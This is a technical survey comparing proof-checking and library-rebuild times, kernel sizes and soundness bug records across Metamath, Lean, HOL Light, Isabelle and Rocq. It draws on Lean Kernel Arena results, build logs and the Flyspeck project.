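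Virtual CPU time adds up the work of all threads, so it doesn't show how much time running them in parallel saves. In a June 2026 run by the Lean Kernel Arena, the checker sonanoda used 16.9 minutes of virtual CPU time on Mathlib but finished in 6.3 minutes of real time.

Virtual CPU time also counts every instruction equally, even when the processor has to wait for data from memory. On the synthetic test app-lam, which used 2.1 GB of memory, sonanoda needed 4.8 seconds of virtual CPU time and 11.8 seconds of real time, because the processor executed 2.4 billion instructions per second, less than half the nominal rate. A checker that uses a lot of memory may therefore take longer in practice than its virtual CPU time.

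The arena runs in rounds, and results are comparable only within a round because the checkers, the tests and the Lean version change between rounds. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds*, no round had closed by August 2026. The results below come from the round in progress in late November, with version 4.35.0 of the official kernel and a 68.7-minute time limit for Mathlib.

### Mathlib in 63 seconds or 54 minutes

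Of the 36 checkers in the Lean kernel arena, 25 accepted Mathlib. Five declined it, three ran out of time, two wrongly rejected it, and one crashed. The table shows some of the 25 that accepted it, including the fastest and the slowest.

| Checker | Language | Virtual CPU time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 63.0 s | 5.0 GB |
| gruszka | Rust | 77.2 s | 2.7 GB |
| rpylean | Python | 96.3 s | 4.4 GB |
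| pestka | Aver | 4.15 min | 3.5 GB |
| kefir | Rust | 5.68 min | 2.5 GB |
| con-agua | x86-64 assembly | 10.9 min | 11.7 GB |
| nanobruijn | Rust | 13.1 min | 6.8 GB |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 min | 5.9 GB |
| official kernel, development version | C++ | 27.3 min | 9.9 GB |
| official kernel | C++ | 33.7 min | 9.9 GB |
| kiota | Rust | 36.8 min | 6.3 GB |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 40.3 min | 9.9 GB |
| tenet-hs | Haskell | 53.5 min | 11.5 GB |

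Nano-lean is 32 times as fast as the official kernel and 51 times as fast as tenet-hs. It also gave the right answer on all 247 tests that have one. Rpylean accepted four of the invalid proofs, so its time deserves less weight because it may be skipping work that a correct checker has to do.

Memory use doesn't follow the same order. Kefir needs 2.5 GB, the least of any checker that accepted Mathlib and less than half the size of the export file. A computer with 16 GB of memory could run several copies of kefir at once, but only one of the official kernel.

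Most of the speed-up happened within a year. In January, people in Breitner's discussion thread wondered why nanoda was almost twice as fast as the official kernel. In November, nanoda was still about that much faster than the official kernel, but several newer checkers were much faster than nanoda. The official kernel's development version is also faster, taking 19% less time than the release.

### Why some Lean checkers are faster than others

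The programming language explains little of the difference in speed between Lean checkers. Lean4Lean provides the cleanest comparison, because it is a direct rewrite of the official C++ kernel with the same algorithmic improvements, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*. It takes 20% longer than the original, which Carneiro attributes to the Lean compiler. The two fastest checkers are written in Rust, but so is kiota, which was written from scratch and is slower than the official kernel, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*. Con-agua takes ten times as long as nano-lean, even though it is written in assembly, which gives its author full control over the processor. Rpylean's name suggests that it uses RPython, a restricted form of Python that compiles to machine code, so it probably lacks Python's usual overhead.

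How a program is compiled can matter more. The arena runs kefir and pestka both as ordinary programs and in WebAssembly, a portable format that also runs in web browsers. WebAssembly increases kefir's time by a third, to 7.62 minutes, and pestka's almost fivefold, to 19.2 minutes.

Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, attributed its lead over the official kernel to simpler data structures and memory management. These are possible because nanoda has only one job, while the official kernel also has to serve the rest of a larger system. Bailey also thought that nanoda's way of numbering variables might help it reuse earlier results, but was less sure of this. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* notes that nanoda can check theorems in parallel and uses four threads in the arena, but this cannot explain a lead in virtual CPU time.

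An experiment with nanoda's code shows how much the treatment of variables matters. De Bruijn, the creator of Automath, proposed replacing variable names with numbers. In the function λx. λy. x + y, for example, y becomes 0 and x becomes 1, because λy stands between the use of x and the λx that introduces it. When nanoda enters a function's body, it must go through the body to replace the function's variable with a new symbol. Its offshoot nanobruijn keeps de Bruijn's numbers and leaves the body unchanged.

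One drawback of the numbers is that some of them have to increase by one when an expression moves inside another function. Nanobruijn postpones this by storing a pointer to the old expression together with the amount to add. Expressions that differ only by such a shift can then share one copy in memory, and nanobruijn can reuse results from one depth at another. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote all the changes to nanoda's code, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"*.

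The effect depends on the proof:

| Test | nanoda | nanobruijn |
|---|---|---|
| app-lam, with functions nested ever more deeply | 4.33 s | 0.033 s |
| shift-cascade, with 1,000 definitions that each use the previous one | 0.006 s | 0.26 s |
| grind-ring-5, an algebraic proof that an automatic command found | 1.37 s | 6.34 s |
| Mathlib | 16.0 min | 13.1 min |

Nanobruijn is about 130 times as fast on app-lam because it avoids repeatedly traversing the long bodies. On shift-cascade it takes about 40 times as long, presumably because the postponed shifts pile up and each new definition has to pass through all the earlier ones. On Mathlib the change saves 18% of the time but uses 15% more memory. A different treatment of variables alone therefore can't explain a factor of 32.

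The arena includes no explanation of nano-lean's speed, but its results on other libraries give some evidence about the cause. The next table shows speed in megabytes per second, which is the size of each export file divided by the virtual CPU time. Cedar is a language for writing access rules, and people have written proofs about it in Lean. CSLib is a computer science library.

| Library | Export file | Official kernel | nanoda | nano-lean |
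|---|---|---|---|---|
| Init, Lean's basic definitions | 332 MB | 5.0 | 8.9 | 84 |
| Std, Lean's standard library | 557 MB | 5.0 | 9.7 | 90 |
| Cedar | 863 MB | 5.9 | 11.4 | 88 |
| CSLib | 2.3 GB | 4.1 | 8.9 | 102 |
| Mathlib | 5.9 GB | 2.9 | 6.1 | 94 |

Nano-lean is at least 15 times as fast as the official kernel on every one of these libraries, so a few unusual theorems in Mathlib can't explain its lead. Its speed also varies little between libraries, while the official kernel and nanoda are slower on Mathlib than on the others. Mathlib probably contains more comparisons that are slow for these two, and nano-lean either does them in fewer steps or caches more of the results.

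Nano-lean executes about 3,400 instructions per line of Mathlib's export file, and the official kernel executes about 108,000. Nano-lean's running time is nearly proportional to the file's length, so it may spend much of that time reading the text and making one simple pass over each expression. If so, a more compact file format would speed up nano-lean considerably but make little difference to the official kernel.

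File size is a poor guide to checking time when a proof involves a lot of computation. The reachability test is only 18 MB, but the official kernel takes 23.5 seconds to check it, or 0.8 MB per second. Even nano-lean checks it at only about 10 MB per second.

### Metamath and Lean in the same unit

O'Rear's instruction counts for Metamath can be converted to the arena's virtual CPU time. Smetamath takes 5.8 billion instructions (0.97 seconds), compared with 378 billion (63 seconds) for nano-lean and 12.1 trillion (33.7 minutes) for the official kernel.

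O'Rear mentions that set.mm had once been 22 MB but does not give its exact size in June 2016. By 2019 it had reached 34 MB. The table uses these two sizes as lower and upper limits for the June 2016 size.

| Checker and library | Instructions | Virtual CPU time | Instructions per byte | MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smetamath, set.mm, 2016 | 5.8 billion | 0.97 s | 170–260 | 23–35 |
| metamath.exe, set.mm, 2016 | 24.7 billion | 4.1 s | 730–1,120 | 5–8 |
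| nano-lean, Mathlib, 2026 | 378 billion | 63.0 s | 64 | 94 |
| nanoda, Mathlib, 2026 | 5.8 trillion | 16.0 min | 980 | 6 |
| official kernel, Mathlib, 2026 | 12.1 trillion | 33.7 min | 2,060 | 3 |

In total, smetamath needed 65 times fewer instructions than nano-lean and about 2,100 times fewer than the official kernel. Per byte, though, nano-lean needed the fewest. This difference reflects the file formats more than the checkers' efficiency. In set.mm, a single letter can refer to a theorem and require a whole substitution, whereas an average line of the Lean export takes 53 bytes to describe one part of an expression. Set.mm also contains comments, which a verifier can skip quickly.

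The library has grown since 2016, and the number of proofs roughly doubled between 2019 and 2025. If the number of instructions rose in proportion, smetamath would now need around 10 billion. But metamath-knife verified the library in 0.57 seconds in October 2025, and a processor would have to execute about 18 billion instructions per second to get through 10 billion in that time. The developers have probably made the verifier more efficient since 2016. At the arena's rate, a processor would execute about 3.4 billion instructions in 0.57 seconds.

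If Metamath takes 3.4 to 10 billion instructions to check the present set.mm, nano-lean takes about 40 to 110 times as many to check Mathlib, and the official Lean kernel takes about 1,200 to 3,600 times as many. Mathlib has about six times as many theorems as set.mm by the published totals, so the ratios per theorem are roughly 6 to 18 for nano-lean and 190 to 580 for the official kernel.

These ranges are wide, and they would be uncertain even with exact instruction counts, because the published totals count theorems differently, the theorems vary in length and difficulty, and the Lean checkers also have to check definitions. Even so, better programming has cut the work of checking Lean proofs by a factor of 32, which is more than the factor of 6 to 18 that remains between nano-lean and Metamath. The gap between metamath-knife and Lean's official kernel is therefore largely due to the kernel's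 implementation rather than the design of Lean.

It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap comes from Lean's design. Nano-lean has to infer types and compare expressions by computation, which a Metamath verifier never does, but it also has to read a file over a hundred times as long. A compact binary export would help separate these two effects.

### Rocq's standalone checker

Rocq's counterpart to these programs is rocqchk, formerly coqchk, which the Rocq Prover documentation describes as a tool for validating compiled libraries. It reads the compiled files and type-checks the proof objects in them again. Normally it also checks the library's dependencies. The Arch Linux manual page lists options to skip the dependencies and to trust selected modules without checking them. Rocqchk can also report its memory use and the axioms the library assumes.

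There seem to be no published measurements of rocqchk's time and memory use on a large library such as Mathematical Components or CompCert, at least none on stated hardware that are comparable to the figures for Metamath and Lean. Anyone who measures this would have to say which modules rocqchk trusted, since trusting the dependencies can remove most of the checking.

Re-checking a Rocq proof may take longer than building it. Rocq can use its virtual machine for long computations during a build, but rocqchk evaluates everything with the slower standard method. The standard method takes roughly twenty times as long as the virtual machine to confirm that 1002²⁰¹ leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 17. A complete check of a library with many proofs by reflection could therefore take much longer than the build.

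Type checking can also be slow when a script changes a goal in several steps, for example by unfolding a definition and then simplifying the result. Each step may be easy, but the proof object doesn't record them, so the type checker has to establish without them that the first statement equals the last. According to *Notes from the CoqPL 2024 Q/A session*, this is a typical reason why type checking can take longer, sometimes exponentially longer, than running the commands that built the proof. Rocq does this check when it first accepts the proof, and rocqchk repeats it.

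The closest available measurements are for Blanqui and Gontard's translated HOL Light proofs, which Rocq checked at 1.7 MB per second of elapsed time for the base library and 1.2 MB per second for the analysis library. These runs used the ordinary Rocq program to read source text on many threads, whereas rocqchk reads compiled files. The proofs also consist of very small steps that no Rocq user would write, so these speeds are a poor guide to how long rocqchk would take on a typical Rocq library.

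Even a careful measurement of rocqchk would not separate the time due to Rocq's logic from the time due to its implementation in rocqchk. For Lean, this distinction became clear only after dozens of people had written checkers for the same file format. Rocq has no comparable collection of independent checkers, and rocqchk could be as far from the best possible speed as Lean's official kernel turned out to be.

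## Time to rebuild whole libraries in HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq and Lean

Rebuild times include the searching, simplifying and elaborating that a re-check skips. Most figures come from build logs and from people who timed builds on their own computers. Hardware, settings and library versions vary, so small differences between the reported times mean little.

### Mathlib from source

Ullrich (2026) reports in *A deep dive into Lean's processing pipeline* that Mathlib's more than 9,000 files built in 9 minutes 30 seconds on an AMD EPYC 9455, a server processor. The build kept about 23 cores busy on average, for a total of 3.6 hours of processor time. Ilin's build five months later took 36 minutes on 16 processors and used 8.99 hours of processor time. Mathlib did not grow nearly enough in those five months to explain the difference. Ilin used a shared machine, and cloud providers often count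 one physical core as two processors, so an hour of processor time there may represent much less work.

Older computers take far longer to build a library. In March 2025, the same version of Mathlib took 15 minutes to build on a desktop with a Ryzen 9 9950X and 32 GB of memory, and 6.5 hours on a computer with an Intel Core i5-8250U laptop processor and 16 GB (Dvořák 2025, *Mathlib as a PC benchmark*).

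Extra processors shorten build times only up to a point. Limperg (2025), in *Better Mathlib build scaling on v4.19.0-rc2*, timed Mathlib builds with two versions of Lean on Amazon servers of different sizes.

| Cores | Lean 4.18 | Lean 4.19, release candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 min 15 s | 30 min 17 s |
| 32 | 19 min 36 s | 17 min 58 s |
| 64 | 16 min 1 s | 12 min 49 s |
| 96 | not timed | 11 min 38 s |
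| 192 | not timed | 12 min 51 s |

Lean must finish a file's imports before it starts on the file, so many cores sit idle for part of the build. The newer version can also work on several theorems within a file at once, which speeds up the build on 64 cores but not on 16. Going from 16 to 96 cores makes the build 2.6 times as fast but uses nearly 19 core-hours instead of 8.

### Where the time goes in a Lean build

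Typeclass inference is the largest known part of Mathlib's build time. A typeclass is a kind of structure, such as "commutative monoid", that a type may have. When a script applies a theorem about commutative monoids to the real numbers, Lean searches a large hierarchy of structures for the definition that makes the real numbers a commutative monoid. According to Lean FRO (2024), the organisation that develops Lean, a Mathlib build in January 2024 took 5 hours of single-core time, including 1 hour 46 minutes (35%) for typeclass inference.

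*Growing Mathlib* provides an independent clue to typeclass inference's share of the build. Mathlib used to have a class for ordered commutative monoids, which combined algebra with order, so Lean also searched the ordered structures when checking whether something was a commutative monoid. After Yuyang Zhao separated the algebra from the order, typeclass inference took 20% less time and the whole build became about 6% faster, which would make typeclass inference about 30% of the build. A similar change to Mathlib's classes of functions, by Anne Baanen, cut the number of instructions executed in the whole build by 19%. Both changes reorganised the library without making its mathematics easier, so rebuild times depend partly on how well a library suits its proof assistant.

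In 2025 the `simp` tactic took about 14% of the build time and other tactics took 7%. Some of this time may also be counted under typeclass inference, which tactics call constantly.

Interpretation is another large part of the build time, because Lean runs much of Mathlib's own automation through an interpreter instead of compiling it to machine code first. Murrills (2026), in *radar*, noticed that Mathlib's benchmark reported about 3 hours of interpretation for a 13-minute run, and guessed that the figure was the total across all threads. A new style checker that Murrills was writing would have added 11 minutes to that total. If the guess is right, the checker would make the run less than a minute longer.

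The kernel accounts for a small share of the work in building Mathlib. In February 2026 Jovan Gerbscheid reported in the Zulip Chat Archive that a correction had saved 696.2G, or 0.39% of the build. If G stands for billions of instructions, the whole build executed about 178 trillion, which would take 8.3 hours at six billion per second. That is close to the processor time in Ilin's log. Lean's official kernel needed 12.1 trillion instructions to re-check Mathlib the previous November, or about 7% of the build. The true share is probably a little lower, because Mathlib grew in the meantime and the re-check included reading a large text file. The rest of the build consists of reading the scripts, elaborating them and searching for proofs.

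### Isabelle and the Archive of Formal Proofs

Huch and Bode (2022), in *The Isabelle Community Benchmark*, asked Isabelle users to time a fresh build of the analysis library HOL-Analysis. The 669 results, from 54 types of processor, ranged from 107 seconds to more than 11 hours. A typical home computer took about five minutes. Three results were far slower than expected. Huch and Bode traced two of them to badly configured computers, one of which was short of memory and was moving data to and from its disk. Both computers came much closer to the rest once their settings were corrected. Huch and Bode could not investigate the third result and left it out of their analysis.

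Expensive servers did poorly. One with two AMD Epyc 7742 processors took 184 seconds, compared with 108 for a 12-core Intel i7-12700K. Builds were fastest with 8 to 16 threads and became much slower with more. Huch and Bode think the main reason is garbage collection, in which a single thread looks for memory the system no longer needs while all the others wait. In earlier measurements, garbage collection took up to 30% of processor time with 16 threads.

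The Archive of Formal Proofs is far larger, and by 2024 a build took four to eight hours on one powerful server. Isabelle's developers rebuild the archive to see what a proposed change would break, and they think nobody will wait more than 45 minutes for the result. Because builds took so much longer, known problems in Isabelle's libraries often went uncorrected. In *Distributed Parallel Build for the Isabelle Archive of Formal Proofs*, Huch and Wenzel (2024) therefore divided the work among eight computers with Intel i9 processors and 64 or 128 GB of memory each. They compared Isabelle's ordinary way of assigning jobs with a new scheduler that uses the running times of earlier builds.

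| June 2024 | Ordinary: elapsed | Ordinary: processor time | Scheduler: elapsed | Scheduler: processor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle distribution | 8 min 10 s | 2.8 h | 9 min 12 s | 4.0 h |
| Archive without slow entries | 42 min 16 s | 37.4 h | 35 min 40 s | 65.0 h |
| Archive with slow entries | 49 min 9 s | 45.9 h | 40 min 50 s | 73.8 h |
| Archive with very slow entries too | 2 h 7 min | 50.9 h | 1 h 59 min | 77.0 h |

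The scheduler saved less than seven minutes on the archive without its slow entries and used 74% more processor time, because running more threads in parallel adds overhead. The very slow entries added about five hours of processor time in the ordinary mode but more than doubled the elapsed time, because they are long jobs that Isabelle can't divide among many machines.

The archive has kept growing, but its elapsed build time has changed little. For the 2025 release, with 5.3 million lines, Eberl's *The Archive of Formal Proofs* reports build times of 10 minutes for the distribution and 45 minutes for the archive without its very slow entries, again on eight machines.

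### HOL Light and Rocq

HOL Light's base library took 74 seconds to load in 2024. Its analysis library, Multivariate, took two and a half hours in 2026, in a run that also recorded every inference. Recording had made the base library take 1.7 times as long. If the same ratio holds for Multivariate, an ordinary run would take about an hour and a half.

Rocq has no central library to rebuild, and Huch and Wenzel point out that it also lacks a uniform build tool, so each project has its own build setup. They cite Reichel and colleagues, who tried to build old versions of open-source Rocq projects automatically and had problems with 68% of the versions. Individual projects can time their builds, but a total for Rocq would depend on which projects it included.

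### Saved images and cached files

In Huch (2024), *Building lean/mathlib*, Carneiro explains that most Mathlib users download its compiled files instead of rebuilding the library. In January 2024 these files took up 3.1 GB on disk, or 200 MB compressed for the download. Lean maps them directly into memory instead of reading and converting them, so importing all of Mathlib took 1.5 seconds, compared with 10.6 seconds for a smaller set of files under Lean 3. Users who download the files rely on the computer that built them, unless they re-check the proof objects.

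Isabelle saves the state of a session as a heap image. The image for its basic logic library, HOL, is about 200 MB, or 50 MB compressed, and takes 0.3 seconds to decompress. Building HOL takes about two and a half minutes. Isabelle can load one image and continue from there, but it can't combine two. A project that needs theories from two separate images has to load one and process the other's theories again. Huch and Wenzel estimate that this repetition increases the work of processing the archive by a factor of about 1.75. Lean stores each file's results separately, and a new file can import any number of them.

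After a change, the system ideally rebuilds only what the change affects. Under Lean's new module system, proofs are private to their file, so correcting a proof need not trigger a rebuild of every file that uses the theorem. Researchers have built tools for Rocq that trace which proofs depend on a changed definition and run only those. Huch and Wenzel object that this isn't enough when someone changes a tactic, because any script that calls the tactic may fail.

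HOL Light cannot pass a theorem from one session to another without proving it again. This became a problem for the Kepler conjecture, whose proof was too large for one session.

### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 (about 74%) of space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, but the referees could not fully certify it because so much of it was computer calculation. Hales then started Flyspeck, a project to prove the conjecture formally, and it finished in 2014. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) estimates that the project took 20 years of work and produced half a million lines of proof scripts.

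*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes a proof in four parts. The main text reduces the conjecture to three large calculations.

| Part | System | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | HOL Light | 300 pages of mathematics | 5 h at 2 GHz |
| List of possible counterexamples | Isabelle/HOL | 2 billion graphs to examine | a few hours |
| Linear programs | HOL Light | 43,078 programs | 15 h at 2.4 GHz |
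| Nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light | more than 23,000 inequalities | 5,000 processor-hours |

The inequalities account for more than 99% of the time. The team checked them in July and August 2014 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, mostly on 32 cores at once, in less than a week. In October, a second run at Radboud University, on 60 Xeon processors at 2.3 GHz, took six days and 9,370 processor-hours. Both runs checked the same inequalities, so the processor-hours needed for the same work can vary by almost a factor of two.

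A simple case shows what these hours went into. Suppose HOL Light has to prove that x − arctan(x) is positive for every x between 1 and 2. Since arctan(x) lies between 0.785 and 1.108 there, interval arithmetic places the result between −0.11 and 1.22, which doesn't show whether it is always positive. A better method starts from the value at the midpoint, about 0.517, and uses the first and second derivatives to limit how far the function can move from it. This gives a range from 0.108 to 0.927, so the function is positive. The real inequalities have up to six variables, and HOL Light often has to divide the region into many small boxes and repeat the calculation for each.

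A separate search program first decides how to divide the region and how many digits each calculation needs. HOL Light then carries out the calculation, and its kernel derives every addition and multiplication as a theorem. The search program does not have to be trusted, because a bad division only makes the proof fail. For the linear programs, an outside program likewise finds multipliers for a list of inequalities. HOL Light multiplies the inequalities by these numbers and adds the results to reach a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −0.2974. The team found the multipliers once and saved them, and the 15 hours do not include that search.

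Isabelle examined two billion graphs in a few hours by translating the definitions into a program in the language ML, running it and accepting the program's answer as a theorem. This is much faster than deriving every step, but users have to trust the translation and the ML system as well as the kernel.

To combine results from many HOL Light sessions, the team modified the program to accept a theorem from another session without proof. Before accepting the theorem, the program checks that its statement and all the definitions, types and axioms it depends on match in both sessions.

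Flyspeck also provides a rare measurement of how much time HOL Light spends finding proof steps. The team recorded every kernel step of the main text and replayed the recording in a new session. The replay took 40 minutes at 2 GHz, compared with five hours for the scripts. Checking the steps therefore took at most 13% of the original time, and finding them took the rest.

### The five systems side by side

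The table gives the most complete figures for one large library in each system. A dash means the table lacks that figure, though someone may have measured it.

| System and library | Library size | Proof objects | Re-check | Rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath, set.mm | 45,488 proofs (June 2025, Wheeler) | 34 MB for about 23,000 proofs (2019, Carneiro) | 0.57 s, one thread (October 2025, Bartlett) | the same operation |
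| HOL Light, Multivariate | 40,728 theorems (2026, hol2dk documentation) | 135 GB recording (2026, Blanqui and Gontard) | – | 2.5 h, including the recording (2026, Blanqui and Gontard) |
| Isabelle, Archive of Formal Proofs | 300,000 lemmas, 5.3 million lines (2025, Eberl) | – | – | 2 h 7 min on 8 machines, 50.9 processor-hours (June 2024, Huch and Wenzel) |
| Rocq, Mathematical Components | 150,000 lines (2025, *Growing Mathlib*) | – | – | – |
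| Lean, Mathlib | 285,000 theorems (August 2026, Rothgang), 2.33 million lines (September 2026, Ilin) | 5.9 GB export file (November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena) | 33.7 min official kernel, 63 s fastest checker, virtual CPU time (November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena) | 36 min on 16 processors, 8.99 processor-hours (September 2026, Ilin) |

The fairest comparison of rebuild times is between Isabelle and Lean, because Huch built Lean's Mathlib in March 2024 on an Intel i9-12900K, one of the two processor models in the Isabelle cluster. The build took 28 minutes and seemed to use all 24 of the processor's threads, so it needed at most 11.2 hours of processor time. Huch (2024) counted the theorems and lines of both libraries in August 2024 in *Isabelle as Systems Platform*.

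| 2024 | Archive of Formal Proofs | Mathlib | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems | 271,000 | 151,800 | 1.8 |
| Lines | 4.37 million | 1.56 million | 2.8 |
| Processor time | 50.9 h | 11.2 h | 4.5 |
| Time per theorem | 0.68 s | 0.27 s | 2.5 |
| Time per line | 42 ms | 26 ms | 1.6 |

Isabelle appears to take 2.5 times as long as Lean per theorem but only 1.6 times as long per line. If the repeated work caused by heap images multiplies processor time by 1.75, then without that work Isabelle would take slightly less time per line than Lean. Using the new scheduler's 77 hours instead would raise both ratios by half.

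Lines are a poor unit for other reasons too. Van Doorn (2025), in *2 million*, announced that Mathlib had reached 2 million lines in October 2025, and Kevin Buzzard replied that more than 300,000 of them were said to be blank. The library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, has 47 lines per theorem, compared with 16 in Isabelle's archive and 10 in Mathlib. Time per line also depends on what the lines do. Flyspeck's half a million lines took an average of 36 milliseconds each if one counts only the main text's five hours, and about 36 seconds each if one includes the nonlinear inequalities. In an extreme case from Isabelle's archive, three lines in the theory Lorenz_C1 take about 50 hours of processor time on average test hardware. The theory can hardly have taken that long in the builds of the full archive, since all the very slow entries together added only about five hours.

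Theorem counts also depend on which theorems are included in the library. About a fifth of set.mm consisted of "mathboxes" in 2021, according to the Zulip Chat Archive. Contributors use these sections to develop their own material with more freedom than in the main part. Metamath's verifiers check mathboxes along with the rest of set.mm, whereas comparable drafts for Mathlib stay outside the library until reviewers accept them.

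One could instead compare libraries by the mathematics they cover. On Wiedijk's list of 100 well-known theorems, Eberl counts 92 for Isabelle, 89 for HOL Light, 82 for Lean and 79 for Rocq, while Metamath had 74 in 2023. The scores are close, though the libraries differ greatly in size. A library with a high score can double in size without gaining a point. The list also omits software verification, although about half the articles in Isabelle's archive analyse or verify particular algorithms. It would be better to time the checking of one theorem, with everything it depends on, in all five systems, though the proofs might take different routes and rest on foundations of different generality.

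### Is Metamath's library easier, or was the search already done?

*Mathematics in the Computer* (Carneiro 2021) put set.mm's lead over Mathlib in compilation time at about 1,000 to 1, when Mathlib still used Lean 3 and was much smaller than it is now. Rebuilding Mathlib in 2026 takes roughly 18,000 to 52,000 times as many instructions as checking set.mm, if the estimates of 178 trillion for Mathlib and 3.4 to 10 billion for set.mm are right. People who doubt that Metamath deserves credit for this usually argue either that its contributors have already done the proof search or that its mathematics is easier.

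The instruction counts make it possible to divide the gap into four factors.

| Source of the gap | Factor |
|---|---|
| Search and elaboration: Mathlib rebuild against the official kernel | 15 |
| Kernel implementation: official kernel against nano-lean | 32 |
| Number of theorems: Mathlib against set.mm | 6 |
| Remaining difference per theorem: nano-lean against Metamath | 6 to 18 |

The first reason is right but explains only a factor of 15. The corresponding factor for Flyspeck's main text was 7.5. Skipping the search makes checking about ten times as fast in both systems, but Metamath's lead over a Mathlib rebuild is more than a thousand times larger than that. The factor also depends on the checker. With nano-lean instead of the official kernel, search and elaboration make a rebuild take about 470 times as long as a check.

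The difficulty of the mathematics could account for part of the last factor, the one of 6 to 18. A harder theorem takes longer to check only if its proof is longer or its expressions are larger. In HOL Light, the average theorem in the analysis library takes about four times as many steps as one in the base library, so a difference of this size between Mathlib and set.mm would not be surprising. But the factor also includes the effects of Lean's conversion checks, its checks of definitions and its much larger file. Even if difficulty explained the whole factor, most of the overall gap would have other causes.

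Searching for proofs in Metamath also took time, mostly the contributors' own. In his 2023 slides, Carneiro concedes that Metamath's proof-writing tools lack the small-scale automation of HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq and Lean, so people often find by hand the steps that `simp` would find for a Lean user. Nobody has recorded how many hours this took.

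## Kernel size, soundness bugs and verified checkers

A checker may be fast because it skips something it should check. A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept a false theorem. One false theorem puts every result in doubt, since any statement follows from a contradiction. A small kernel has less code that could contain such errors, and it is easier to read in full, rewrite in another language or prove correct.

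### How much code has to be correct

Line counts for the five systems cover different things. A commenter on Hacker News put HOL Light's kernel at about 500 lines in one file and noted that Lean's is a directory of C++ files. In a mailing-list exchange with Ringer, Paulson named a single file, thm.ML, as Isabelle's kernel, but added that "everything that comes before" it counts too, including library code for syntax and concurrency. The Coq 8.20 source package, which includes Rocq's list of serious bugs (*critical-bugs.md*), has 234,429 lines of ML, and the kernel is only part of that.

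| System | Size of the core | Trusted code outside the count |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath | about 300 lines of Python in one verifier | Python itself, and the tools that check definitions and grammar |
| HOL Light | about 500 lines of OCaml | a file of general functions, the OCaml compiler, the program that displays formulas |
| Isabelle | one ML file and the library code before it | the ML compiler and its runtime system |
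| Rocq | part of 234,429 lines of ML | the OCaml compiler, and C code for the virtual machine |
| Lean | one directory of C++ files | the C++ compiler, Lean's runtime system, a library for large numbers |

In every system, people read the output of the program that displays formulas, not the kernel's data. If that program shows two different symbols the same way, a true theorem can look false.

The software underneath a kernel can also make it unsound. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1 (August 2026) describe two such errors. Lean's runtime system counts the references to each object in memory. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, this counter could overflow and corrupt the memory, which could allow a proof of a contradiction. The other error was in GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers. Versions before 6.3.0 give wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's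 portable Linux releases had used version 6.1.2. Neither error is in Lean's kernel code, so reading that code would not have revealed them. Lean's developers now build with the newer GMP and limit the size of numbers in the kernel to 128 MB by default, which still allows more than 300 million digits.

Less than three weeks later, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean 4.33.1 displaying its usual check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The bug was in a low-level function that extracts substrings, also outside the kernel.

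### The bug record of Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light

Rocq has the most detailed public record of soundness bugs. Its developers' list starts with version 8.0 (2004), and by version 8.20 (2024) it included 49 fixed bugs, six open ones, and one more fixed bug that probably nobody could have exploited.

| Part of the system | Fixed bugs |
|---|---|
| Evaluating and comparing expressions | 19 |
| Universes, the levels that prevent a type from containing itself | 7 |
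| Typing rules | 6 |
| Conflicts between axioms and libraries, and errors in floating-point operations | 6 |
| Modules | 5 |
| Direct access to the components of a record | 3 |
| Other | 3 |

The largest group of errors comes from the programs that make conversion fast, including the virtual machine and native compilation. One of these programs confused constructors when a type had more than 256 of them. Another gave different Rocq names the same name in OCaml. Explicit checking avoids this whole group but makes proofs longer.

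Some bugs went unfixed for years. An error in the rules for recursion over inductive types entered Rocq in May 2006, and Maxime Dénès fixed it in January 2014. Rocq's separate checker, rocqchk, contains neither the virtual machine nor native compilation, and four of the six open bugs don't affect it. Enrico Tassi found one of the fixed bugs by running rocqchk on Mathematical Components.

Two of the open bugs concern Print Assumptions, a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem. According to VulnCheck's *coq and rocq prover print assumptions omits unsafe universe checking*, the command can fail to report that someone switched off universe checking. Rocqchk rejects the resulting file, but users who run only Print Assumptions get less protection than they may think.

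Rocq versions after 8.20 also contained errors. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) describes one, in versions through 9.2.0, in the part of Rocq that makes sure recursive functions terminate. Red Hat tracked another error in the same versions. If a user disabled the universe check inside one module, part of the kernel left it disabled after the module ended.

Fewer soundness bugs are well known in Isabelle and HOL Light, but both have had unsound versions. In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle/HOL's rules for definitions allowed a hidden circularity between constants and types that led to a contradiction. Isabelle's developers then tightened the rules. A later discussion on Isabelle's mailing list concerned circular reasoning through multithreading.

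HOL Light relies on OCaml to protect its theorems, but some OCaml features let a program get around that protection. Users know about these loopholes and have long tolerated them. In the 2018 FOM mailing-list discussion *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, one participant said that users usually just take care not to exploit the known bugs. This is reasonable when people check their own work, but it doesn't protect against a person or program trying to get a false theorem accepted.

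### A false refutation of the Collatz conjecture

According to Carneiro, no kernel soundness bug was reported in any release of Lean 3. Lean 4 kept the kernel in C++ but added fast arithmetic, direct access to the components of structures, and nested inductive types, partly to improve performance, and these additions introduced soundness bugs.

An inductive type consists of everything a given list of constructors can build. The natural numbers, for example, have the constructors 0 and suc. An inductive type is nested if a constructor's argument uses it inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel must check each inductive definition and generate a rule for recursion over it.

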